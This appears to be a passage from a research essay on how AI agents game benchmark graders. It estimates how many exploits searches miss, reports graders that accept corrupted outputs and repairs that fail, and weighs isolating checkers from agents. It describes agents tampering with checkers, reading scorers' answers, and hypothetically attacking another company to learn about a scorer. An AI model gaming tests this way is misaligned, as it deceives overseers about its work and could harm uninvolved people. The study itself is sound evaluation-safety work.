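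Zhong and colleagues say that their searchers missed publicly reported exploits that required "creative leaps". A search is limited by the ability of the model running it, and repeating the search with the same model doesn't remove that limit. Sonnet 5.5 gamed 35 of Rajan's 49 tasks at least once in three runs. The published totals imply that it gamed 21 of these in all three runs, eight in two, and six in only one. Ecologists estimate how many species their surveys missed by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. Here that gives 6² / (2 × 8), or about two more tasks. So three runs probably found nearly all the tasks Sonnet 5.5 could game, but this estimate doesn't cover what a stronger model could find.

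The new model itself may therefore be the best tool for finding exploits. Zhong and colleagues argue that models of the same generation tend to find similar exploits, so one is unlikely to miss what another would find. This works only if the model searches as hard when told to cheat as it would when cheating helped it complete a task.

Some loopholes can be found without an attacker. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, damaged them in known ways, such as scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, and ran them through the real graders. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. Simple attacks by a model had missed all five, and a longer search had failed on the four it completed. This supports the structural view, because the method examines only the grader. But the method doesn't show how a model would exploit the errors that a grader misses.

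Repairs also need checking. When a model judged whether new tests had closed the loopholes in eight tasks, it approved seven. Rajan ran the tests and found that only one repair worked. A repair can also be too strict. At one stage, KernelBench's repaired checker blocked every attack and also every honest solution.

The share of tasks with a loophole also does not predict how often gaming will occur. On DeepSWE, another software benchmark, Rajan found loopholes in 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. But among 1,344 passing solutions from five leading models, only 12, or 0.9%, were confirmed as wrong. Both figures are lower bounds, and models made the final judgements.

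### Which decisions need the exact route

The separate workspace in Zeng and colleagues' experiment shows how much a developer can do knowing only the family of gaming routes. To decide to move a checker out of an agent's reach, a developer needs to predict that some agents will tamper with checkers, but not how. Against attackers who couldn't see the code, this step alone reduced success from 70% to 30%, more than two thirds of the total improvement. Against attackers who had read the code, it reduced success only from 99% to 96%, and nearly all the later progress came from finding and closing particular loopholes.

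| Decision | What the developer needs to forecast |
|---|---|
| Isolate the checker, restrict permissions or remove impossible tasks | The family |
| Choose where to search first, for example among combinations of tools that nobody has tested | The family |
| Delay a release to allow a wider search | The family and a rough rate |
| Repair a checker | The loophole |
| Write a monitor for one behaviour, or use SimHack to estimate when it will take over | The route |

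A developer deciding whether to give agents access to live systems needs to estimate the worst route in the family, and common routes are a poor guide to it. An agent might try to pass a test by reading the scorer's answer, which mostly damages the test result, or by attacking another company to learn about the scorer, which harms people who had nothing to do with the test. The developer therefore can't rely on the average rate of gaming and should limit what agents can reach even if the search found only harmless routes.
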